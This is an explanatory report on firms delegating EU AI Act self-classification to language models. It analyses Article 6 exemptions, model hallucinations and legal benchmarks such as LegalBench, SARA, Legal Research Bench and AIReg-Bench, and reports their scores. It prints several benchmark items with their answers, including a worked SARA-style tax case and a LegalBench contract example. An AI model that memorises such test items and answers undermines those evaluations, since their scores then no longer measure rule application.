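# Delegating compliance judgments to language models and the errors that follow

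## How firms come to classify themselves under the law

A compliance judgment is a decision about whether a legal rule applies to given facts and, if so, whether the facts satisfy it. Firms make these judgments constantly, usually with no official present. For example, an importer picks the tariff code for a shipment, and an employer decides whether a driver is an employee or a contractor. A self-classification is a firm's own decision about which legal category its product, activity or system falls into, and much of what the law then requires of the firm depends on it.

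A firm can now leave all or much of the decision about its legal category to a language model. This is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Whether the model picks the right category matters well beyond the firm, because an authority may never check the answer.

The judgment has four parts. First, someone has to find the version of the rule now in force. Second, they have to work out what its categories mean, which in European law usually involves reading the recitals (numbered explanations at the head of a statute) and any official guidance. Third, they have to establish what the product does, for whom, and what the firm tells its customers about it. Fourth, they have to decide whether those facts fit the category, and two careful people can agree on the first three parts and still differ on the fourth. Article 6 of the EU's Artificial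 Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act), which separates high-risk AI systems from the rest, illustrates all four parts.

### Why the first decision falls to the firm

Under the AI Act, the provider first decides whether its AI system is high-risk. The provider is roughly the firm that develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, supervise that decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

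The European Commission explains that classification follows a system's intended purpose, in line with existing EU product safety law. The amended statute, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So the firm sets the purpose that decides the category before anyone outside it has seen the product. The provider must also settle the category before release.

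A legislature could instead have an official examine every system before sale. But most AI systems carry no extra duties under the Act, so a licensing office would spend most of its time on products that need no further regulation under it. Self-classification avoids that work, but it lets firms choose their own category when they gain most from a light one. Measuring how accurately they choose requires field audits.

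A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category through wording alone, which the law firm Paul, Weiss calls a matter of "substance, not presentation". If the provider's materials present a system as useful for nearly everything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not help if the examples and marketing promote them.

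### Article 6 and its exemptions

There are two routes into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices, or that serves as a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
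- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment, including access to self-employment
- essential services, public and private
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Working in one of these areas does not make a system high-risk. Each area has a closed list of uses, and only those count.

High-risk status under the EU AI Act is expensive for a system's provider. Before release, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission, the provider must also run a quality management system and register the product in a public EU database. A system remains high-risk even when a human makes the final decision, because human oversight is one of the duties that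 come with that status.

Article 6(3) lets out some systems that fall within an Annex III use but pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. Any one of four conditions will do. The examples here come from the European Commission's draft guidelines:

- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
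- (b) It improves the result of finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A check for anomalies in a teacher's grading qualifies.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment, such as pointing an official to the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision.

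The European Commission wants all four to be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rules out any separate assessment of how risky the system is. A provider therefore argues mainly about what kind of task the software performs, and much less about how much harm it could do.

The conditions are not as clearly separated as their lettering suggests. The draft treats changing the format of data as a narrow procedural task in its general chapter, but converting file formats as a preparatory task in its chapter on recruitment. It also exempts a tool for organising CVs as "narrow procedural" while citing point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The outcome is the same under either condition, but a provider has to record which one it relies on and why, and any person or software looking for the answer in the Commission's text will find two different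 ones.

A system that falls within an Annex III use and profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting who will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height need not be. The rule covers some systems that look harmless at first. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks hiring decisions for departures from past practice. Condition (c) could exempt this software, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

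A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before release and show it to an authority on request. Under the draft guidelines, the documentation should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls within Annex III, which condition exempts it, and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the exempted system, a requirement that was kept despite a proposal to abolish it.

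### Application dates and the draft guidelines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same new dates. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* includes late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision among the legislature's reasons for the delay.

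The guidelines are late too. Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, but it did not release a draft until 19 May. Comments closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance firm Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be in draft. They will not be binding even after adoption, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

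### A duplicate remover that learns to rank

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that removes duplicate job applications. Some candidates apply both through a job board and on the employer's site, and the tool deletes the second copy.

The provider must first decide whether the tool is an AI system, which under the Act must infer from its input how to generate an output. A script that compares two files character by character and deletes exact matches may well fall outside that definition, so Article 6 would not apply. This example therefore assumes that the tool uses a trained model to find copies that differ in layout or phrasing.

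Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including analysing and filtering job applications. The provider of a tool that removes duplicate applications should assume that point 4(a) covers it, because the European Commission includes even interview schedulers and automatic acknowledgement emails before exempting them. An exempted system needs a written exemption and registration, which are not required for systems outside Annex III.

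The exemption looks easy to claim. Recital 53 of the Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, gives a system that detects "duplicates among a large number of applications" as an example of a narrow procedural task, which matches condition (a) nearly word for word. The tool processes personal data, but it does no profiling because it compares documents with one another and draws no conclusion about the applicant. The provider documents its assessment, registers the tool and sells it without the high-risk duties.

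However, the recital is about detecting duplicates, and this tool deletes them. In a similar example about visa files, the European Commission exempts software that marks exact duplicates, provided it does not filter out or hide documents. A tool that deletes near-matches could delete a corrected CV, or the application of a different person with a similar history, and so deprive someone of a chance at the job. It would be safer to flag the copy and let a recruiter delete it.

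Now the company adds a feature. Once the duplicates are gone, the tool scores the remaining applications against the job advertisement and lists the best matches at the top. The rule has not changed, but the facts have, and the exemptions fall away:

| Test | Duplicates only | Duplicates and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, point 4(a) | Probably inside | Inside |
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Yes, with some doubt about deletion | No: scoring and ranking go beyond it |
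| (b) Improves finished human work | No need to rely on it | No: nobody has assessed the applicants yet |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions | No need to rely on it | No: the tool assesses new applicants |
| (d) Preparatory task | Arguable | No: the tool evaluates each applicant |
| Profiling | No | Very likely |
| Result | Exempt, with documentation and registration | High-risk |

Ranking people by suitability uses their personal data to evaluate their ability to do a job. This closely matches the definition of profiling, which would rule out the exemptions by itself. The profiling entry still calls for caution, because the European Commission's own example of a job-matching and ranking tool is high-risk under point 4(a) and does not mention profiling. Recruiters' ability to override the list does not change that result, since the ranking is still a primary input to their decision.

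The company might try to keep the exemption for the duplicate remover by calling it a separate module. The draft guidelines allow this only for functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The argument is weak because the ranker works on whatever the remover leaves. If the employer, rather than the software company, turns the tool into a ranker, Article 25 of the Act can make the employer the provider, who would then have to classify the tool again.

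### Where a language model enters

A firm could give any of these steps to a language model. In a simple arrangement, an employee fills in a questionnaire about the product or uploads its technical documentation. Software searches a collection of legal texts for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a step known as retrieval. The model returns a verdict, perhaps with reasons and citations. A person may then check the verdict against the sources, skim it, or let it enter the compliance file without review.

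Parts of this already exist as products. The consultancy DSE offers a free questionnaire, the *EU AI Act Risk Classifier*, which uses a few answers to assign a tier (prohibited, high, limited or minimal). A fixed decision tree could do the same. A language model can also work from free text, such as a product manual, which makes the method easier to use on messy facts but harder to check. A small public record of the review step exists for a related task, matching the Act's duties to a company's internal controls. Saxton's *EU AI Act* (2026) covers 31 items and dates the AI-assisted draft 9 November 2026 and the author's review the following day.

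A language model that relies on what it learned in training may give a rule that has since changed. For example, a model trained before July 2026 could easily give 2 August 2026 as the start date of the Annex III duties. Retrieval helps only if it fetches the right passage. The European Commission's draft gives the old dates in one sentence and the postponement in the next, so software that cuts documents into short extracts could return the old dates without the postponement.

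Missing facts are a separate problem, because the model has only the information someone gave it. An employee may write that a tool "organises applications" and leave out, perhaps innocently, that it also ranks them. The sales brochure, which counts as evidence of the tool's intended purpose, may describe the ranking in full, but nobody thought to upload it.

Models can also hallucinate, meaning they state something false or invented as fact, such as a fifth exemption or a court case that does not exist. Retrieval gives a reviewer real text to compare with the answer, but it does not ensure that the answer follows from the text. A model can quote condition (a) perfectly and still wrongly apply it to a tool that ranks people.

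### Two kinds of error and who pays for them

A false negative is a finding that a rule does not apply when it does, or that it has not been broken when it has. Classifying the ranking tool as exempt would be a false negative, and job applicants would bear most of the harm. According to the European Commission, an employer using a high-risk system has to tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them, and they may have a right to an explanation. The Commission also says that the provider has to take measures against biased data. If the firm misclassifies the tool, it will probably do none of this, and applicants at the bottom of the list may never learn that a tool ranked them.

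The firm saves money, at least until an authority checks its classification. The authority can then order the firm to make the system comply, and fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The draft guidelines tie the power to penalise misclassification to cases where the provider meant to circumvent the rules. It seems that a firm that made an honest mistake, including one copied from a model's answer, would first have to correct it.

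A false positive is an incorrect finding that a rule applies or has been broken. If the model classifies the plain duplicate remover as high-risk, the provider pays for a conformity assessment and a quality management system that the law does not require. Customers may pay more, or a small company may drop the product. According to recital 7 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU legislature rewrote the definition of "safety component" in 2026 because the old one lacked "the necessary clarity" for providers to classify their systems and risked making the high-risk category too broad.

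False positives cost firms money, so firms have good reason to pay for a second opinion that might catch them. A false negative looks like good news to the firm that receives it. Even a mild one can do some damage. If a model places the duplicate remover outside Annex III when it is inside and exempt, applicants lose very little, but the provider skips the registration, and the authority never gets the database entry from which it would have learned that there was an exemption to check.

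## Tests of legal recall, research and rule application

When a firm asks a language model about its legal category, the model may recall the law from its training, research it by finding and reading the text, or do both. It then has to apply the rule to the firm's facts.

A firm can make up for a model's poor recall of rules by giving it the current text, but has no such easy remedy if the model applies the rules poorly. Yet many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, combine the results for both abilities into one percentage.

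### Recalling the law

Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested little besides recall. They asked models without a search tool direct questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases and checked the answers against court records. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in 88%. Both models are long out of date. Random cases are also a hard test, since the text that models learn from probably contains little about most court decisions.

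*LegalBench*, a widely used collection of legal tests for language models, showed a similar weakness. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) assembled its 162 tasks, many written by lawyers and legal scholars, and ran 20 models on them. Five tasks test recall, for instance by asking for the text of a rule or the citation for a quotation. GPT-4 averaged 59.2% on these, and 89.9% on tasks that required it to apply a rule to facts and name the outcome. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap does not cleanly measure the difference between recall and rule application, but newer evidence also shows weak recall.

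### Looking it up

Vendors of legal research software connected models to legal databases, and some advertised the result as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* by asking tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes for such systems. The range is good evidence that retrieval does not eliminate errors, but it is weaker evidence of the current error rate because the products have changed since the test.

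A newer test compares the same models with and without search tools. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 practising attorneys write and review 413 open questions on US law, which took about four attorney-hours per question. The questions use new fact patterns, so a model cannot simply recall the answer. Each question has a rubric listing the items a correct answer must contain, a little over nine on average. With the tools, a model can search the web and a database of court opinions, read pages and consult what it has saved, for up to three hours per question.

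The main scoring method, known as all-pass scoring, counts an answer as correct only if it meets every item on the rubric and every link it cites leads to the authority it names. A second score gives partial credit, weighted by the importance of each item.

| Score | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass, no tools | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
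| All-pass, with tools | 42.9% | 40.0% | 20.8% | 12.6% |
| Partial credit, no tools | 63.0% | 57.9% | 60.8% | 42.6% |
| Partial credit, with tools | 85.4% | 83.4% | 75.4% | 68.0% |

Without tools, even the best of the thirteen models answered fewer than one in eleven questions fully correctly. Bad links may explain part of the drop, since a model without web access cannot check them, but partial credit also fell, by 25.6 points on average. Models from the first half of 2026 can evidently recall a good deal of law, but seldom everything needed to answer a question.

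Recall and research ability also vary independently. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview earned slightly more partial credit than GPT-5.5 without tools, but got about half as many questions fully right with them. Searching more did not help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and scored 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 and came first. Drozdov and colleagues report that the stronger models focused on reading and checking authorities, while the weaker ones kept searching.

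Scores have since risen. Vals AI, the company behind the test, keeps a live ranking of models on its 208 unpublished questions. As of 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the *Legal Research Bench* ranking with 55.77%. Three other models are at 55.29%, a difference of one question.

The results by subject are fairly encouraging for compliance work. The ranked models averaged 39.9% on administrative and regulatory questions and 15.9% on family law, and the best model on regulatory questions reached 69.7%. The hardest type of question required a model to reconcile several authorities, for instance because courts disagree or two legal regimes interact. Models averaged 20.7% on these questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. Scores on questions about whether a rule was still good law were close to the overall average of 28.4%.

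A firm classifying software under the AI Act has to reconcile the statute with its amendments, its recitals and draft guidelines that are not always internally consistent. Legal Research Bench covers only US law, so it does not directly measure how well models would do that task.

### Invented sources and real sources that do not support the claim

"Hallucination" covers two failures, one much harder to catch than the other. A model may invent a source, which a reviewer can usually discover by looking it up. It may also cite a real source that does not support the claim, which the reviewer can notice only by reading the passage and thinking about it. For example, a model might cite recital 53 of the AI Act as support for deleting duplicates, when the recital covers only detecting them.

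There are intermediate forms as well. A LexisNexis representative told UNC Law Library that the company sorts suspected hallucinations into four kinds:

- a citation that is fictional
- a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation
- a fictional quotation attributed to a real case
- a fictional holding, meaning a legal conclusion the court never reached, attributed to a real case

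The last of these is the most dangerous for a compliance file, because the citation looks right and the link works. Courts have found invented and misused sources in filings.

Published rates often combine these failures. The 17% to 33% reported by Magesh and colleagues includes wrong statements of law as well as unsupported citations, so it is not a rate of invented cases. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of runs met every item on the rubric but failed because a link was dead or led to something other than the named authority. The overall rate of runs with bad links is at least that high, since the 4.3% excludes runs that also failed for another reason. Even when a link leads to the right document, the document may not support the claim. The rubric catches some of these errors, when the misused authority leads to a missing or wrong element in the answer.

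### Applying a rule the model already has

The rule-application tasks in LegalBench come closer to a compliance judgment. In one, the prompt includes the rule that a commercial code governs the sale of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. It then describes a contract in which Alice sells Bob a bicycle for $50. The correct answer is that the code applies. Twelve of the 162 tasks involve matching a legal rule to a set of facts in this way.

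One of the twelve tasks tests whether a model can judge compliance with the US Telemarketing Sales Rule, which among other things requires sellers to disclose the total cost and quantity of goods before a sale. In one of its 50 hand-written cases, a company breaks the rule by selling a customer "a handful of frisbees" at a very reasonable price, disclosing the shipping cost but not the total cost or exact quantity. Guha and colleagues included only clear cases and expected many non-lawyers to find the task easy. They excluded situations where lawyers could reasonably disagree, such as whether a misleading statement was important enough to count as "material".

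A correct verdict did not always come with a correct explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain how the rule applied, a legally trained grader found 82.2% of its explanations free of error. Only 79.7% contained analysis, rather than just restating the rule and the facts and announcing a result. In the telemarketing task, models sometimes found a violation but cited the wrong part of the rule. A provider claiming an exemption under the AI Act must document its reasons, so such a mistake would matter even if the verdict were right.

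Scores on the full LegalBench have risen much higher since then. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking, updated on 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56%, while GPT-3.5, one of the stronger models of 2023, has 64.37%. Progress at the top has become slow. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is only a point and a half behind the leader, and the top fifty models are within five points of one another. This may be because the remaining questions are hard or because some answers in the key are debatable, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

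#### A tax case, step by step

The Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) tests how well models apply longer chains of rules. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They edited nine sections of US tax law to refer only to one another, then wrote 276 cases with a yes-or-no answer and 100 that ask how much tax someone owes. The yes-or-no cases come in pairs, with a provision that applies in one case but not the other.

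Here is an invented case of the same type. A court granted Alice and Bob a divorce decree in 2016. In 2017 Alice is 67 and lives alone. She has $40,750 of income left after every deduction except the extra one for older taxpayers. How much tax does she owe for 2017?

1. **Marital status.** Under section 7703(a)(2), a person legally separated from a spouse under a decree of divorce does not count as married. Alice is unmarried.
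2. **Extra deduction.** Section 63(f) allows $600 for a taxpayer aged 65 or over. Paragraph (3) replaces $600 with $750 for someone who is neither married nor a surviving spouse. Alice deducts $750, which leaves a taxable income of $40,000.
3. **Tax rate.** Section 1(c) covers unmarried people. For a taxable income over $22,100 but not over $53,500, the tax is $3,315 plus 28% of the amount above $22,100.
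4. **Arithmetic.** The amount above $22,100 is $17,900, and 28% of that is $5,012. Adding $3,315 gives $8,327.

A model that overlooks paragraph (3) would deduct $600 and get $8,369. That answer would be only $42 off, but SARA's usual scoring requires the exact amount to the nearest dollar. The yes-or-no version could ask whether section 7703(a)(2) applies to Alice in 2017. In the paired case, she and Bob would live apart without a court decree, and the answer would change to no.

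The dollar amounts in SARA come from the edited statute and differ from those in force today. A model that uses current amounts from memory will therefore get the tax wrong. This makes SARA a better test of whether a model applies a stated rule than most legal questions, where memory and the supplied text give the same answer. Researchers can also test for reliance on memory by deleting or altering the rule in a LegalBench prompt.

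#### From GPT-3 to GPT-5 on the tax cases

In the original study, the language models of 2020 did poorly on SARA. A program that the researchers wrote by hand in Prolog, a language for logical rules, solved every case. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) left out the 100 tax-amount cases because GPT-3 handled large numbers badly.

By 2025 some models could solve most of these cases. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave each model all nine sections and asked for the tax owed. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 cases exactly right, DeepSeek-R1 got 74 and GPT-4.1 got 48. Always answering zero would have scored 5. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5 and may do considerably better on these cases.

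The researchers also looked for ways to catch the errors. The simplest was to ask the same model twice and accept the answer only if both attempts agreed. For GPT-5, this reduced the wrong answers from 24 to 9 while keeping 73 correct ones, and it left 18 cases for a human expert. In another method, the model translated the facts of the case into Prolog, and a program applied a version of the statute that people had already encoded. Given similar solved cases as examples, GPT-5 got 86 cases right and 9 wrong with this method, and gave no usable answer in 5.

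Both methods would transfer only partly to classification under the AI Act. Two independent mistakes rarely produce the same dollar figure, but two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match, so agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Encoding the statute in advance works in SARA because the ambiguity was removed from the dataset. Whether a divorce decree exists is a question of fact, but whether software "materially influences" a hiring decision depends on how one reads the phrase.

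### Complete legal assignments

Firms rarely have such tidy facts. In May 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, published its Legal Agent Benchmark to test models on whole pieces of legal work. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which the model receives an instruction and a client's documents and must prepare a piece of work for a lawyer to review.

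LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one such task, about the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The model has to review eight important contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk and write a memorandum for the board. Graders check 57 criteria relating to nine legal issues hidden in the documents, and the model fails the task if it misses any criterion.

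Gemini 4 Argon came first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a run of Harvey's 120 unpublished tasks dated 19 November 2026. It met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks. Gaps like this are almost inevitable when the lists of criteria are long. If a model meets each criterion 96.3% of the time and its misses are independent, it will meet every criterion on a list of 57 about 12% of the time (0.963⁵⁷ ≈ 0.12).

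The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the same benchmark, with a separate check for hallucinations. Three AI judges compare each piece of work with the documents the model received, and a task scores zero if the work contains a serious hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% and averaged 0.03 serious hallucinations per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria (96.0% against 94.4%) but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, which reduced its score to 8.9%.

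A model can therefore cover nearly everything a lawyer asked for and still insert false statements, which a checklist of required points will not detect. These rates do not update Magesh and colleagues' 17% to 33%, because they measure errors per long document, against a fixed set of files, while the older study counted faulty answers to research questions.

Progress on this benchmark is hard to track because the rules have changed. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 14.2% in July, when 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. The company warns against comparing those results with its current version, which has revised tasks, different judges and the new hallucination check. Vals AI's version also uses its own software and judges. Muse Wonder Full, another Meta model, completed 23.33% of tasks on that version and scored 13.1% on Artificial Analysis'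 version.

### What an average score hides

LegalBench's overall average depends mostly on how well a model reads contracts and policies. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of AI models, counts 118 of the 162 tasks as interpretation. The twelve tasks on reaching a legal conclusion contain 2,227 of the 89,485 items, or about 2.5%, so a model could fail most of those items with little effect on an average over all items. Most of the tasks are also yes-or-no questions, on which guessing should get about half right, so a score of 88% is closer to the result of guessing than it appears.

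Two models can swap places in a ranking when the mix of questions changes. On LegalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fifth with 87.40% and Claude Opus 4.8 ranks fifty-third with 83.57%. On the live Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 20.67%. A firm that used LegalBench scores to choose between them for legal research would have picked the model that scored lower on the research benchmark.

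Averages can hide weak spots even within a single task. The hearsay task in LegalBench tests whether a model can identify hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In 2023 GPT-4 got 97% of the standard examples right, but only 45% of the statements offered for another purpose, which are not hearsay. There were only 20 of these, so the exact figure means little. But the model's trouble with statements that resemble hearsay and fall outside the rule is relevant to self-classification, because many exemptions work in a similar way.

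Some questions have doubtful answers. In one example from Vals AI, models had to recall where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer was Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered Rule 5, which covers later documents, and mentioned Rule 4 further down, and the grader marked it wrong. Both rules deal with notice and the question does not specify which kind, so a lawyer would probably have asked. Vals AI itself calls the question tricky because of this ambiguity.

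Models could also score higher because they saw the test questions during training. SARA has been public since 2020 and LegalBench since 2023, and Guha and colleagues thought some tasks might already have leaked into the training data of the commercial models they tested. A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer without applying any rule. Vals AI and Harvey keep their main test questions private for this reason, so the lower scores on their tests are a more credible guide to unfamiliar cases.

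When the task is to classify a product, both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores can mislead. An answer could earn 85% partial credit even though it missed an exception and therefore misclassified the product. All-or-nothing scoring can fail an answer for omitting a supporting statute that would not have changed the verdict. An intermediate measure uses only the most heavily weighted items in Legal Research Bench, which include the central legal conclusion. Across the thirteen models, Drozdov and colleagues found at least one of these items missing on 29.5% of questions. By that measure, models from the first half of 2026 got the main points right about 70% of the time, although they gave a fully correct answer to far fewer questions.

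Whether 70% is a good score depends partly on how often lawyers would succeed, and few of these tests measure that. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, a follow-up to Vals AI's February 2025 report on legal AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with human lawyers and found that the AI tools were at least as accurate. Legal Research Bench has no such comparison for its strict scores, so 55.77% does not show that a model is worse than a lawyer, since a busy lawyer might also omit one of nine required items.

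Lawyers do not always agree on whether an answer meets a grading standard. When three attorneys graded a sample of model answers for Legal Research Bench, their agreement rate on individual rubric items was 83.4%. GPT-5.4, which grades the full benchmark, matched the attorneys' majority view on 87.4% of the items. This makes it about as reliable as a single attorney at grading answers to these questions, which were chosen because lawyers could agree on the answers.

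## Benchmarks that ask for a compliance verdict

A firm that has found the right article of the AI Act still has to decide how it applies to its own product. Since 2025, several research groups have built tests in which a model makes that decision, either by judging whether a system complies or by assigning it a risk category. The most careful test covers only systems already classified as high-risk. There is much less evidence on how well models classify systems, which in practice is the first step.

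### Rating documentation against the Act

In *AIReg-Bench*, a model reads an excerpt from a system's technical documentation and rates how likely the system is to comply with one article of the AI Act. Providers publish almost none of this documentation, so Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write it for fictional systems. These systems have eight uses from Annex III, including hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. The excerpts cover five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. There are 120 excerpts, three for each combination of use and article, with one steered towards compliance and two towards a violation.

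Six annotators with legal training (two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student) produced the answer key. Three of them read each excerpt and rated its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions, but only the annotators could look things up.

One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which warns city traffic centres of hazards. Its training data comes mostly from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimates the risk there. The provider adjusted the model but could not fully correct the problem, and put a warning in the documentation. The annotators gave ratings of 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10, which covers data. The annotator who chose 2 found the provider's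 justifications unreasonable, but avoided a 1 because the article has few bright-line requirements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3, on the grounds that the provider had documented the bias thoroughly without resolving it.

Marino and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the median of the three annotators. Their main statistic, weighted kappa, sets the model's errors against the errors that chance would produce:

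κ = 1 − (average squared gap between model and experts) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the model did no better than a random shuffle of its ratings among the excerpts. The formula squares the gaps between ratings, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' median on 72 of the 120 excerpts, was one point off on 41, and was further off on 7. Its average error implies that it missed each of those 7 by two points. The average squared gap is (41 × 1 + 7 × 4) ÷ 120, or 0.575. Chance would give about 4.2, so the kappa is 1 − 0.575 ÷ 4.2, or 0.863.

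The signed bias is the average of the model's rating minus the experts' rating, so a positive number means the model was more lenient. The bias can be near zero even when the model makes many errors, because ratings above and below the experts' cancel out. GPT-5 had a bias of −0.067 but differed from the experts on 42.5% of excerpts.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Signed bias | Same as experts | Above experts | Below experts |
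|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
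| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

### Models that rate compliance too high

OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance above the experts in 54.2% of excerpts (65) and below them in 1.7% (2). Nearly all its errors were therefore in the direction of a false negative, and GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini also tended to err in that direction. However, half the models were stricter than the experts on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too strict three times as often as it was too lenient.

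Some one-point differences in rating would not change a firm's decision. Marino and colleagues also scored the models on a yes-or-no basis, treating ratings of 4 and 5 as compliant and the rest as non-compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did slightly better than all the others, although it had matched the experts' exact rating on only 41.7% of excerpts. o3 mini was still last.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found similar leniency in a different task. GPT-4o graded model-written answers to the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave much higher marks than the human examiners. The gap was widest on the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, where the examiners found weaknesses that GPT-4o largely overlooked. This kind of error matters for compliance work because a provider's technical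 documentation is also likely to be fluent and to cite the right articles.

Asking GPT-4o for a stricter verdict made it less lenient but also less accurate overall. The standard instructions in AIReg-Bench told models to be "rigorous but fair", and Marino and colleagues tested GPT-4o again with "harsh but fair". Its bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error rose from 0.558 to 0.642 points. The harsher wording seems to have lowered ratings without making the model any better at telling good documentation from bad. This result is for one model, released in 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

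### How far three lawyers agree

The annotators often disagreed, and a model's score can be no more reliable than the answer key behind it. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

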